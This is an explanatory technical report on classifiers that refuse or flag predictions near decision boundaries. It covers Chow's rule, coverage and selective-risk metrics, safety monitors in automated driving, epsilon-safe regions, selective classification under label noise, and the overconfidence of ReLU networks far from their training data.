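# Refusing or flagging a classifier's predictions near class boundaries and in uncertain regions

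## What refusing a prediction means

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes, such as tumour or no tumour, pedestrian or no pedestrian. Normally it assigns every input to one of its classes, even when there is very little evidence for any of them. Classification with a reject option adds a rule that withholds some of these predictions from automatic use. Researchers also call this selective classification or abstention, and it overlaps heavily with what engineers of cars and aircraft call safety monitoring. This report uses "refusal" for all of these. The theory goes back to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, attributes the recent revival to the growing number of applications.

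In *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to predict whether vehicles in a platoon would collide after the leader braked. A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together under automatic control and exchange messages by radio. They simulated 20,000 braking manoeuvres, with starting speeds between 10 and 90 km/h and gaps between 4 and 9 metres. They labelled a run "collision" if a gap shrank to a set minimum, for example 2 metres, and "non-collision" otherwise.

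Each run is a list of numbers, including the speeds, the gaps, the masses, the leader's braking force and the quality of the radio link. The set of all possible lists is the input space, and each run is one point in it. The classifier gives every point x a safety score h(x), where higher means more clearly safe. (Carlevaro and colleagues use the opposite sign.) A positive score yields the label "non-collision" and a negative score yields "collision". The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary, where the label switches.

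Suppose a manoeuvre scores 0.02, where clear cases score around 3 or −3. The label is "non-collision", but a slightly heavier vehicle or a gap a few centimetres shorter might have changed it. Many classifiers also convert the score into a class probability, an estimate of how likely the input is to belong to the class. Logistic regression uses 1/(1 + e^(−h)), which turns 0.02 into 0.505 and 3 into 0.95. These probabilities can be inaccurate. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that they are often too high in neural networks.

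Designers set the threshold on a calibration set, labelled examples that they kept out of training. Scores on the training examples would be misleading because the classifier has already been fitted to them. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) gives this as the reason most methods hold data back. To accept 80% of cases, designers rank the calibration cases by confidence (in the braking example, by how far the score lies from zero in either direction) and put the threshold at the 20th percentile. If only a mistaken "safe" does harm, the rule can be one-sided and accept "safe" only where h(x) exceeds some positive threshold, a part of the input space called the safety region.

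### A wrong prediction and a dangerous situation

A score near zero suggests that the label may be wrong, not that the situation is dangerous. The two are easy to confuse in the platoon because the label is itself about danger. A manoeuvre that scores −3 will almost certainly end in a crash, so the prediction "collision" is almost certainly right. A rule aimed at likely errors should let that prediction through, and does, because the vehicles need the warning.

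The gap is much wider in perception, where the classes are things like trees and pedestrians. Ferreira and colleagues give the examples of a missed pedestrian, which can be fatal, and a tree labelled as a street lamp, which may not change what the car does. They also cite work by Dreossi and others in which an obstacle detector's errors endangered a car only at certain speeds and distances. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for automated driving, splits a crash into a scenario, a hazardous action by the car and the reaction of others. For example, a perception error may lead a car waiting to turn left to set off when an oncoming car is too close, but the two collide only if the oncoming car cannot stop in time.

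Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, give figures for a stopped car ahead. A tracker carries each detected object from one video frame to the next, so a single missed detection has no consequence. The tracker loses the stopped car only after nine misses in a row, and five more lead to a crash. They also scored several monitors on images from a public driving dataset, counting an alarm as useful only when it caught a hazardous miss. A neural-network monitor caught most of the hazardous misses but raised needless alarms on 77% of the images. Their own rule-based monitor raised needless alarms on 3% and caught none of the hazardous misses. Salvi and colleagues consider this a good result, since the car stays available and few hazards remained to catch in the conditions they had already selected. That seems generous, because a monitor that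 catches no hazards hasn't made the car safer. The comparison is also weak because the hazardous cases come to only about ten images.

Refusing predictions can make a system less safe. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) examines an emergency-landing system that picks the least hazardous of several candidate spots. The system's monitor did well when scored only on detecting errors, but much worse when scored on its effect on the whole system. The safety gain was sometimes negative because the monitor had rejected good landing spots.

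Ideally, a rule would refuse a prediction when an error is both likely and harmful. Most published rules estimate only how likely an error is. Ferreira and colleagues propose using hazard analysis to find the regions where an error would matter and building monitors for those regions. They describe the idea as unexplored in this field.

### What happens after a refusal

A system that refuses a prediction can block it so that nothing downstream receives it, pass it on with a label such as "unsafe", or hand the case to a person or another model. Withholding a prediction doesn't by itself make anything safer, because the vehicles are still moving. In every case, something else, called the fallback, has to act in place of the refused prediction.

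Blocking a prediction requires a default action. If the collision classifier gives no answer, the platoon still has to keep some gap, and the default should be a wide one. Labelling a prediction requires a component or person that treats the labelled case differently. Handing over a case requires a recipient with enough time and preferably better information than the classifier had, such as a doctor who can order another test. Ruggieri and Pugnana note that relying on a human's answer may have a drawback even when the answer is correct, because expert time is limited.

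Fallbacks get less attention than detection and may be harder to solve. The standard engineering fallback is a simpler controller that doesn't rely on the faulty component. Such a controller is hard to build for a car that relies on a camera, because it can't locate pedestrians without machine learning. Often the only remaining options are a human driver or the emergency brake. Ferreira and colleagues point out that relying on the driver is hazardous when the reaction has to be fast, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. Some errors allow milder responses. A system that can't distinguish "car" from "truck" could report "vehicle", and one with a failed sensor could recompute its answer from a backup.

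### Coverage and the two error rates

Three quantities describe how a refusal rule performs. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs, the rule accepts 800 of its predictions, and 16 of those 800 are wrong.

| Quantity | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of inputs on which the rule accepts the prediction | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
| Selective risk | Error rate among accepted predictions only | 16 / 800 | 2% |
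| Accepted-and-wrong rate | Share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong | 16 / 1,000 | 1.6% |

Let g(x) be 1 when the rule accepts and 0 when it refuses. Coverage is the expected value of g. The accepted-and-wrong rate is the probability that g is 1 and the predicted label is wrong, and selective risk is that probability divided by coverage. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) estimates coverage and selective risk from a sample by counting, as in the table. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls the accepted-and-wrong rate "generalized risk". This rate never falls as coverage grows. Selective risk changes more sharply. If the rule accepts only the ten most confident of 1,000 predictions and one of them is wrong, selective risk is 10%, while the accepted-and-wrong rate is 0.1%.

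One rule can have a lower accepted-and-wrong rate than another but a higher selective risk. Suppose a rule accepts only 200 of the 1,000 inputs and gets 10 of them wrong. Its accepted-and-wrong rate is 1%, lower than the 1.6% in the table, but its selective risk is 5%, so its accepted predictions are wrong two and a half times as often as those of the rule in the table. A rule that refuses every input has an accepted-and-wrong rate of zero.

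Carlevaro and colleagues define a region so that the probability that a manoeuvre is both inside it and unsafe stays below a risk level ε. They describe this as the probability that a manoeuvre is unsafe given that it is inside the region, but keeping that probability below ε would be a stronger guarantee. If ε is 5% and half of all manoeuvres fall inside the region, up to 10% of the accepted ones could end in a collision. If only a tenth of all manoeuvres fall inside, up to half of the accepted ones could.

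None of the three quantities includes the fallback's errors. The whole system's error rate is the accepted-and-wrong rate plus the refused share times the fallback's error rate on refused inputs. If the fallback errs on 10% of the 200 refused inputs in the table, it adds 20 errors to the 16 already accepted, for a total of 36, or 3.6% of all inputs. Refusal helps only if the classifier would have made more than 20 errors on those 200 inputs. If it would have made 60, refusal cuts the system's errors from 76 to 36, but if it would have made only 15, refusal raises them from 31 to 36.

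Designers usually either cap selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. A third approach assigns a penalty to each refusal, and Chow worked out the optimal rule for this approach when the true class probabilities are known. How many refusals a system can tolerate depends on what happens after each one. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) observe in *Classification with Reject Option* that the tolerable rate may be quite low if every refusal requires a costly expert review and errors aren't catastrophic.

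### Why a rule refuses, and where it sits

In their survey, Hendrickx and colleagues divide refusals by cause. Ambiguity refusal applies where the classes overlap. In the platoon, two manoeuvres with identical inputs can end differently, because the inputs include how often radio messages fail but not which messages will fail. More training data won't remove that overlap. Hendrickx and colleagues also classify as ambiguity the errors of a model too simple for the true pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curved boundary. More data doesn't help here either.

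Novelty refusal applies when the input is unlike the training data. A platoon at 130 km/h is novel to a classifier trained on speeds up to 90 km/h, whatever score the classifier gives it. Novel inputs also come from broken sensors, gradual changes in the environment and deliberate attempts to fool the classifier. For novel inputs, Ferreira and colleagues advise against any fallback that relies on a better estimate, because a sharper image won't produce the right label for an object that belongs to none of the model's classes.

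An input can be both novel and close to the boundary. A system that only has to decide whether to refuse can run one check for each cause and refuse if either check flags the input. Recording the true reason takes more care, for example in choosing the order of the checks.

The survey also sorts systems by how the refusing part, the rejector, connects to the classifier. A separate rejector filters inputs before they reach the classifier, based on the input alone. It works with any classifier and saves computation when the classifier needs a lot of it. But it can't use the classifier's uncertainty about an input, so in practice it is mostly used to reject novel inputs.

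A dependent rejector runs after the classifier and refuses a prediction when a measure of the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. The braking example with the score of 0.02 is of this type. The confidence measure can be based on the score, on disagreement among several models, or on how much the answer changes when the input is perturbed slightly. A dependent rejector can be added to an existing classifier, but it is only as good as its confidence measure. Using one global threshold also assumes that a given confidence value means the same thing everywhere in the input space. Separate thresholds for different regions relax that assumption but need more data.

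In an integrated rejector, classifier and rejector are one model with refusal as an extra output. One version replaces the single boundary with two and refuses any input that falls between them. Training both parts together can improve both, since the model doesn't have to fit cases it will refuse. Ferreira and colleagues are wary of this design for safety work because any change to the refusal rule means retraining the whole model, whereas safety specialists can work on a separate monitor independently.

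Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and others have developed since the late 1990s, supplies both the threshold and a guarantee. For a new input, the method tries each possible label and measures how strange the resulting example looks beside the calibration examples. It keeps every label for which the share of examples at least as strange exceeds ε. The method then drops the true label with probability at most ε for any data distribution, provided that the new and old examples were equally likely to arrive in any order. With two classes, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues accept the prediction when exactly one label remains. They treat two remaining labels as an ambiguity refusal and none as a novelty refusal. But ε limits the error rate over all inputs, including those with two-label answers, which are never wrong, so the accepted predictions can have a higher error rate than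 ε. In the basic version of the method, selective risk equals ε minus the share of empty answers, divided by the share of single-label answers. With ε at 5%, 1% empty answers and 60% single labels, selective risk is 6.7%. A system that relies on one fixed calibration set also needs a failure probability δ, the chance that an unlucky calibration set makes the guarantee fail. The guarantee also doesn't ensure useful coverage. On one small dataset, the version that Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tested gave a single label to at most about 40% of inputs, so no choice of ε could bring refusals below roughly 60%.

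## Mathematical results on where to refuse

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation wrote his 1957 paper (reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977) about devices that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Worn print and electrical noise distort the signal, so these devices can't always tell two numerals apart. Chow assigned a loss to each kind of misreading, to a refusal and to a correct reading, then derived the rule with the lowest average loss. He noted that reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine.

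In the simplest version, a correct prediction costs nothing, any error costs C_e and a refusal costs C_r. Let r(x) be the probability that the best available label for input x is wrong. Predicting then costs C_e · r(x) on average, so refusing is cheaper when

r(x) > C_r / C_e.

The decision on one input doesn't affect the loss on any other, so choosing the action with the lower expected loss for each input also minimizes the total expected loss. If an error has a loss of 5 and a refusal has a loss of 1, the rule is to refuse every prediction with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. With two classes, the more probable label has at most a 50% chance of being wrong, so refusing never reduces the expected loss if the loss from a refusal is at least half the loss from an error.

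The cost of a refusal, C_r, has to include the fallback's own errors. Suppose a radiologist's time costs 0.5 per case, and the radiologist errs on 10% of the refused cases at a cost of 5 per error. Then C_r is 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1. If the radiologist erred more often, the threshold would rise and the classifier would refuse fewer cases.

### Two overlapping classes

Take a single measurement x. Unsafe cases scatter around −1 and safe cases around +1. Both follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and both are equally common. The log of the ratio between the two densities is

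[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2 = 2x.

The log-odds that the case is safe, 2x, can serve as the safety score h(x). The probability of "safe" is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), so the decision boundary is at x = 0, and the more likely label is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^(2|x|)). This error probability exceeds a threshold t when |x| is less than ½ ln((1 − t)/t), which is about 0.69 for t = 0.2.

Under the normal distribution, a safe case falls above 0.69 with probability 62.1% and below −0.69 with probability 4.5%. The probabilities are reversed for unsafe cases, so the rule accepts 66.6% of all inputs (its coverage) and misclassifies 4.5% of all inputs.

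| Threshold t | Refused zone | Coverage | Accepted-and-wrong rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 100% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.2 | −0.69 to 0.69 | 67% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.1 | −1.10 to 1.10 | 48% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | −1.47 to 1.47 | 33% | 0.7% | 2.1% |

Selective risk is well below the threshold in every row with refusals because the threshold limits the risk of each accepted prediction, while selective risk is the average over all accepted predictions.

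As the threshold falls, each additional refusal also removes fewer errors. Going from no refusals to a threshold of 0.2 removes about 34 errors per 100 refusals. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 removes 15 per 100 additional refusals, and lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 removes only 7. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave the general relation behind these figures. When the threshold t is lowered very slightly, the newly refused inputs all have an error probability of almost exactly t, so 100 more refusals remove about 100t errors. Adding up these small steps gives the error rate, so a designer could in principle compute it without any labels by recording how often the rule refuses at each threshold. The result is only as accurate as the probabilities the rule uses.

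### Capping the error rate instead of pricing refusals

Chow's threshold depends on the penalty assigned to each refusal. In *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, Franc and Prusa (2019) point out that this penalty is hard to state in fields like medical diagnosis. They study an alternative that Tadeusz Pietraszek proposed in 2005, which caps selective risk at some level λ and maximises coverage. They prove that the best solution has the same form as Chow's rule. It gives each input the label with the lowest expected loss and accepts the prediction where that loss, r(x), is below some threshold γ.

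Each accepted input with r(x) below λ lowers the average error, which allows the rule to accept an input with r(x) above λ. To accept as many inputs as possible, the designer should add them in increasing order of r(x) and stop when the average reaches λ. The threshold γ is therefore usually higher than λ. In the two-class example, a cap of 6.8% on selective risk leads to a threshold of 0.2, so the rule accepts some predictions that have almost a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If that is too high for an individual patient or manoeuvre, the designer has to cap r(x) itself.

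When many inputs have the same chance of error, the optimal rule under a cap on selective risk may need to accept only some of them, chosen at random. Suppose half of all inputs have no chance of error, the other half have a 10% chance, and the cap is 2%. Accepting only the error-free half accepts fewer inputs than the cap allows, while accepting everything gives a selective risk of 5%. The optimal rule accepts the error-free half plus a random quarter of the rest. Under Chow's cost model, by contrast, accepting and rejecting are equally good for inputs exactly at the threshold. Franc and Prusa expect the difference between the models to be negligible in practice, because few inputs fall exactly on the threshold when measurements are continuous.

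*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* extends this work to the reverse problem, in which the designer fixes a minimum coverage and minimises selective risk. The optimal strategy again accepts inputs in increasing order of r(x) until coverage reaches the minimum.

It also follows that allowing refusals doesn't change which label is best for an input. A designer who knows the true probabilities loses nothing by choosing the classifier first and the refusals afterwards. Joint training, which the integrated rejectors use, can help only when the classifier is imperfect, for example because the model is too simple to fit every region well.

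### When one error is worse than the other

A false "safe" usually does more harm than a false "unsafe". In the two-class example, let a false "safe" cost 100, a false "unsafe" 5 and a refusal 1. If q is the probability that the case is safe, the three actions have these expected costs:

- predicting "safe" costs 100(1 − q);
- predicting "unsafe" costs 5q;
- refusing costs 1.

"Safe" has the lowest expected loss when q is above 0.99, which means 2x > ln 99, or x > 2.30. "Unsafe" has the lowest expected loss when q is below 0.2, which means x < −0.69. Under this rule, the classifier refuses every input with x from −0.69 to 2.30.

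A classifier that minimises expected cost but can't refuse would put its boundary where 100(1 − q) equals 5q, at x = 1.50. The refused zone extends 2.19 below that boundary but only 0.80 above it, so it is centred neither there nor on zero, where the two classes are equally likely.

Coverage falls to 38%, and most of the accepted predictions are "unsafe". Only 5% of all inputs receive an accepted "safe" prediction, although half of all inputs are safe, but those predictions are wrong only 0.5% of the time. The average loss per input drops from 2.04 without refusals to 0.76 with them.

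Designers often use a band of equal width on both sides of the boundary instead. In this example, a band wide enough to protect the "safe" label would run from −2.30 to 2.30. It would refuse a further 28% of all inputs, and for all of them, predicting "unsafe" has a lower expected loss than refusing. A system with unequal losses for its two types of error therefore needs a separate threshold for each label.

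### The ε-safe decision region

The rule above accepts "safe" only where the chance of "unsafe" is below 1%. *Exact characterization of ε-Safe Decision Regions for exponential family distributions* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2025) studies such regions in general. An ε-safe decision region contains every input whose probability of being safe is at least 1 − ε. This condition applies to each input separately, so it is stricter than a cap on selective risk, and stricter still than the condition in the group's 2023 platoon study, which limited only the accepted-and-wrong rate.

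Let p be the share of safe cases, and let f_S and f_U be the densities of safe and unsafe inputs. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that x is safe are p·f_S(x) / ((1 − p)·f_U(x)). A probability of at least 1 − ε means odds of at least (1 − ε)/ε. Writing h(x) for ln(f_S(x)/f_U(x)) and taking logarithms gives the condition

h(x) ≥ −[ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(ε/(1 − ε))].

The function h depends only on how safe and unsafe inputs are distributed. It determines the family of possible boundaries, and p and ε only select one of them by moving the threshold. The two parameters act independently, through the same function.

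The limit for accepting "safe" can shift a lot with the share of safe cases. In the two-class example with ε at 5%, the lowest accepted x is 1.47 when half of all cases are safe, 2.57 when a tenth are, and 0.37 when nine-tenths are. If a designer sets the limit at 1.47 and the share of safe cases then drops from a half to a tenth, the accepted region will include inputs with a 32% chance of being unsafe, and 16% of the accepted "safe" predictions will be wrong instead of 2%.

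Carlevaro and colleagues state the result for exponential families, a group of distributions that includes the normal, gamma and Poisson, and they exclude others, such as the Cauchy. But the fixed shape holds more widely than they claim, because the proof needs only Bayes' theorem and any positive density can be written in the exponential form they assume. The more important assumption is that f_S and f_U stay the same when p changes. In the paper's example, the share of defective electronic circuits varies between production lines with the materials and the workforce, but good and defective circuits look the same on every line. If a new material also changed what a defect looks like, the shape would change too.

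If both classes are normally distributed, the shape of the boundary has an explicit formula. If the classes have the same covariance matrix (the same spread and correlations), the boundary is a flat plane. If one covariance matrix is a multiple of the other, the boundary is an ellipsoid. Other combinations give other quadratic surfaces, such as the hyperbola in the paper's main two-dimensional illustration.

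When the two classes have unequal spreads, the region where the chance of "unsafe" is at most ε can be empty. Suppose safe and unsafe cases are equally common and both follow normal distributions with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for safe cases and 2 for unsafe ones. The chance of "unsafe" is lowest at x = 0, where it is still one in three. No input qualifies for any ε below a third, so the designer would need to measure something else about each case.

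#### Multi Cost SVM

Designers rarely know the densities, so Carlevaro and colleagues also propose learning the region from examples. Their method builds on the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, with a penalty for each training example inside the margin or on the wrong side. An ordinary SVM's boundary can tilt when one class is rare. Their Multi Cost SVM trains several SVMs at once, each with a different balance between the penalties for false "safe" and false "unsafe". The SVMs share one direction and differ only in offset. The shared direction serves as the fixed shape, and the designer picks one offset with a calibration set.

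One simulation tested whether the direction stays fixed, using data from two normal distributions, once with 5% safe cases and once with 95%. The boundaries became more alike as the number of penalty settings grew from one to five to ten, and ten seemed to be enough. In another simulation, the target was to label no more than 5% of unsafe cases as safe. The linear, quadratic and cubic versions mislabelled 0%, 0.2% and 0.9% of unsafe cases, compared with 0.9% for the exact region.

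These figures are weak evidence that the method works. A classifier that never answered "safe" would also score 0%, so the rates mean little without the share of safe cases that each version accepts. The target also differs from the one in the definition. If only a tenth of all cases are safe, a rule that accepts every safe case but mislabels 5% of unsafe cases is still wrong in 31% of its "safe" predictions. Carlevaro and colleagues describe their work as mainly theoretical and acknowledge that the method scales badly as the number of penalty settings grows.

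### When distance from the boundary is a good guide

Many systems refuse inputs close to the decision boundary without estimating probabilities. Franc and Prusa point out that when all errors are equally bad, the optimal rule requires only a ranking of inputs by error probability. Distance from the boundary therefore works as well as error probability if inputs farther away are always less likely to be misclassified.

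This is true in the first two-class example, where the error probability depends only on |x|. It is also true in any number of dimensions when both classes are normal with the same covariance matrix. The log-odds are then a linear function w·x + b, and the distance from the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. Dividing by that length doesn't change the order of the values. Unequal class frequencies change only b, so they don't affect the result either.

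When the classes have unequal spreads, an input farther from the boundary can have a higher chance of error. In the example where both classes are centred on zero, the boundary is at −1.36 and 1.36. The input x = 0 is 1.36 from the boundary and has a 33% chance of error, while x = 2.36 is only 1.00 away and has a 20% chance. A rule that refuses the inputs closest to the boundary would wrongly refuse x = 2.36 before x = 0.

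The platoon classifier takes speeds in km/h, gaps in metres and masses. Changing the units can also change the order of the inputs by distance from the boundary if the boundary is curved, though not if it is flat. The change of units doesn't affect how likely any manoeuvre is to end in a collision.

Franc and Prusa compared distance with a learned alternative on ten public datasets of 6,435 to 581,012 examples. They trained a linear SVM on one part of the data and used its largest output score, as a stand-in for distance, to measure confidence. On a separate part, they trained a second function to rank the SVM's predictions by uncertainty. In training, each wrong prediction adds a penalty for every example ranked at least as uncertain, so the total penalty is smallest when the errors are at the uncertain end of the ranking. They proved that, with full knowledge of the distribution, the function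 that minimises the exact penalty ranks inputs in the same order as r(x). In practice they minimised a smoother substitute on a finite sample, and they did not settle whether this gives the same order.

The learned ranking did better than the SVM score on all ten datasets, though by very different amounts. On one dataset, the SVM's error rate was 7.6%. Refusing the 10% of inputs with the lowest SVM scores reduced it to 3.7%, and refusing 10% by the learned ranking reduced it to 0.4%. On another, the error rate was 6.9%. Refusing 10% by SVM score left it unchanged, while refusing 10% by the learned ranking reduced it to 0.5%.

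The comparison probably makes distance look worse than it is. The score is proportional to distance when there are two classes, but seven of the ten datasets have more. With more than two classes, the distance to the nearest boundary depends on the gap between the two highest class scores, and Franc and Prusa used only the highest score. They single out three datasets, with 7, 11 and 26 classes, where the SVM did better than logistic regression before any refusals and worse afterwards. One of these is the dataset on which refusing by SVM score achieved nothing. The learned ranking also had an extra 40% of the examples to train on in most cases, and its best versions used quadratic features or a neural network while the SVM was linear, so some of its advantage must come from the extra data and flexibility. But logistic regression's probability estimates also did worse than the learned ranking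 on every dataset, so switching from distance to probabilities doesn't solve the problem if the model producing them is too simple.

### Refusing where the candidates disagree

Chow's rule deals with overlap between classes whose distributions are known. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) instead assume that the classes don't overlap but the designer doesn't know the true boundary. The designer has only m labelled examples and a set of candidate classifiers that includes one that is always right.

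One strategy keeps every candidate classifier that labels all the training examples correctly and accepts a prediction only where all of them agree. The true classifier is always among them, so every accepted prediction matches it, and the error rate on accepted predictions is exactly zero rather than just low with high probability.

The easiest case is a single threshold on one measurement, where all inputs above some unknown value are safe and the rest are unsafe. The true threshold then lies between the highest unsafe example and the lowest safe one, and the strategy refuses only the inputs in that gap. With 1,000 examples, the gap contains on average at most 0.2% of new inputs.

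No other rule that guarantees zero error can accept more inputs. If a rule accepts a point on which two of the remaining candidates disagree, it would be wrong in one of two possible cases, because both candidates fit the training data equally well and either could be the true one.

For a finite set of N candidates, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

coverage ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

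With 100 candidates, 1,000 examples and δ at 5%, the strategy accepts at least 92.8% of inputs, and 10,000 examples raise this to 99.3%. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 examples, the guarantee falls to 30%. To keep the same guarantee, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to N, the number of candidates. In ordinary learning without refusals, the corresponding bound grows only with the logarithm of N. El-Yaniv and Wiener also constructed a case that comes within a constant factor of their bound, so no substantially better bound exists for finite sets in general.

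Most real classifiers come from infinite sets, where the guarantee can disappear. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the boundaries are straight lines in the plane and all inputs lie on two arcs, one for each class, that bulge towards each other. Between any two neighbouring training examples, the arc sticks out towards the other class, so some line that fits all the training data cuts off that piece. The lines that fit the training data therefore disagree on every new input, and coverage is zero however many training examples there are.

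For less contrived data, where the inputs come from a mixture of normal distributions, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved a coverage guarantee for linear classifiers. The guarantee depends on the smallest number of training examples that is enough to determine the whole set of remaining candidates. Its constants are so large that, in a two-dimensional problem where ten examples determine that set, the formulas guarantee no coverage until there are on the order of a million training examples. Actual coverage may be far higher than the guarantee.

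The strategy is practical to run for linear classifiers. The program adds each new input to the training set, once as "safe" and once as "unsafe", and checks each time whether a flat boundary can still separate the classes. If it can in both cases, the program refuses. The refused zone is narrow where training examples tightly constrain the boundary and can be wide elsewhere, unlike a rule that refuses within a fixed distance of the boundary.

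#### What label noise changes

The guarantee holds only if the true classifier fits every training example, so a single wrong label can eliminate it. The remaining candidates may then agree on a wrong prediction, or none may remain. In the first two-class example, 15.9% of cases fall on the wrong side of the best boundary, so with more than a handful of training examples, usually no threshold fits them all. A more flexible set of classifiers would include some that fit the noisy labels, but their agreement would not show that a prediction is correct. Zero error isn't attainable in that example, because a case with any value of x could belong to either class.

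Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, therefore set a weaker goal for noisy data, that of matching the best classifier in the set on the inputs the rule accepts. Their rule keeps every classifier whose training error is close to the lowest and refuses where those classifiers disagree. Under a condition on the noise, the refused share shrinks as the sample grows. In the most favourable case covered by the bound, and as long as the classifiers' disagreements stay well behaved, it shrinks roughly with 1/√m instead of 1/m, so halving the refusals takes about four times as many examples.

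The exact method requires finding the classifier with the fewest training errors, which is usually too slow to compute when labels are noisy. Wiener and El-Yaniv approximated the method with SVMs and report that their version consistently beat refusing the points closest to the boundary.

A method that matches the best classifier still makes the errors caused by class overlap. In the two-class example, it would eventually find the boundary at zero, accept almost every input and be wrong about 15.9% of the time. To reduce that error rate, the designer still needs Chow's rule, which requires an estimate of r(x).

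### What the results assume known

Chow's rule is optimal when it uses the true class probabilities, but designers only have estimates. The simplest kind of estimation error is overconfidence. Suppose a model doubles the log-odds in the two-class example, from 2x to 4x. With a threshold of 0.05, it refuses only between −0.74 and 0.74, and the worst accepted predictions have a 19% chance of being wrong instead of 5%. The model still ranks inputs correctly by their chance of error, so a different threshold fully corrects the rule. Designers can estimate that threshold with a calibration set, though the finite sample leaves some uncertainty.

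A bias towards one class is harder to repair. Suppose the model outputs 2x + 1. A threshold of 0.2 then refuses from −1.19 to 0.19 instead of −0.69 to 0.69, so it accepts doubtful "safe" predictions and refuses good "unsafe" ones. Moving the single threshold can't correct both mistakes, but setting a separate threshold for each class can. Accepting "safe" when its estimated chance of error is below 8%, and "unsafe" when it is below 40%, restores the right zone. This works because the bias is the same everywhere. If it varied across the input space, two thresholds wouldn't be enough. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for each class. They report better results with separate thresholds on remote-sensing images from multiple sensors.

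All of these results also assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, apart from the change in class frequency that the ε-safe region allows for. Franc and Prusa say that their method, like most others, covers only uncertainty from overlapping classes. In the two-class example, a reading of x = 8 is seven standard deviations above the average safe case, so it is more likely to come from a broken sensor than from a safe case. But the formula gives log-odds of 16 and an error probability of about one in nine million, so Chow's rule accepts the prediction at any realistic threshold.

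## Why distance from the boundary fails where data are sparse

Chow's rule accepts the reading of 8 because the formula extends the two normal curves into a region with no examples. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, raised a general objection to refusal rules of this kind. Inputs near the boundary are the doubtful ones where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary there runs through the zone where the classes overlap. Where examples are few or absent, the boundary's position depends on the model's built-in assumptions, such as that it is a straight line. Varshney calls distance from the boundary "fairly meaningless" in those regions and advises against using it to trigger refusals there.

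Such gaps appear even when the training set comes from the right distribution, because rare inputs are missing from any sample of realistic size. The gaps matter for safety because, as Varshney notes, harm often occurs in rare and unexpected conditions.

### A linear classifier far from its data

Suppose each case has two measurements, u and v. In training, u is between 1 and 2 for safe cases and between −2 and −1 for unsafe ones, while v is always between −1 and 1. The scores h = u and h = u − 0.5v both classify every training example correctly.

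Now a case arrives with u = 3 and v = 20. The first score is 3, which the logistic formula turns into a 95% probability of "safe". The second is −7, which becomes a 99.9% probability of "unsafe". The case is farther from each boundary than any training example, so a rule that refuses only near the boundary accepts the prediction whichever classifier the designer trained. A linear score grows in magnitude without limit as the input moves away from the boundary, regardless of where the training examples were.

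El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy would refuse this case, because lines that fit the training data classify it differently. But it would accept a case with u = 8 and v = 0, because every such line puts that point on the safe side. This result assumes that the boundary is straight, and there are no training examples near u = 8 to test that assumption.

In *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (cyber-physical systems), Gu and Easwaran (2019) trained an SVM to predict from two sensor readings whether a wall-following mobile robot was turning sharply right. The training examples covered only a small part of the input space, but the SVM was also very confident outside that part. Its accuracy was almost 100% on the training examples and 66% on the test examples. They chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

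### The same problem in neural networks

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that these networks make predictions with almost 100% confidence on inputs far enough from the training data.

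The proof starts from the fact that each unit is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so each class score is a linear function of the input. There are finitely many patterns, and they divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, αx eventually enters one of them and stays there. In that region, the score of class k is

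α(V_k · x) + a_k,

where V_k and a_k are constants. Unless two classes have identical V_k, the gap between the highest score and each of the others grows in proportion to α for almost every x. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, the softmax, depends only on these gaps, so the probability of the top class approaches 1.

For example, with two classes and a gap of 0.2α, the network's confidence is 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all the scores by a constant. Dividing by 5 lowers the confidence at α = 50 to 88%, but it reaches 99.995% again at α = 250. Hein and colleagues conclude that neither temperature scaling nor a refusal threshold on the output can catch these inputs.

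Using several networks doesn't necessarily help. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) shows that, under similar assumptions, various uncertainty measures computed from several ReLU networks also converge to fixed values as inputs become extreme.

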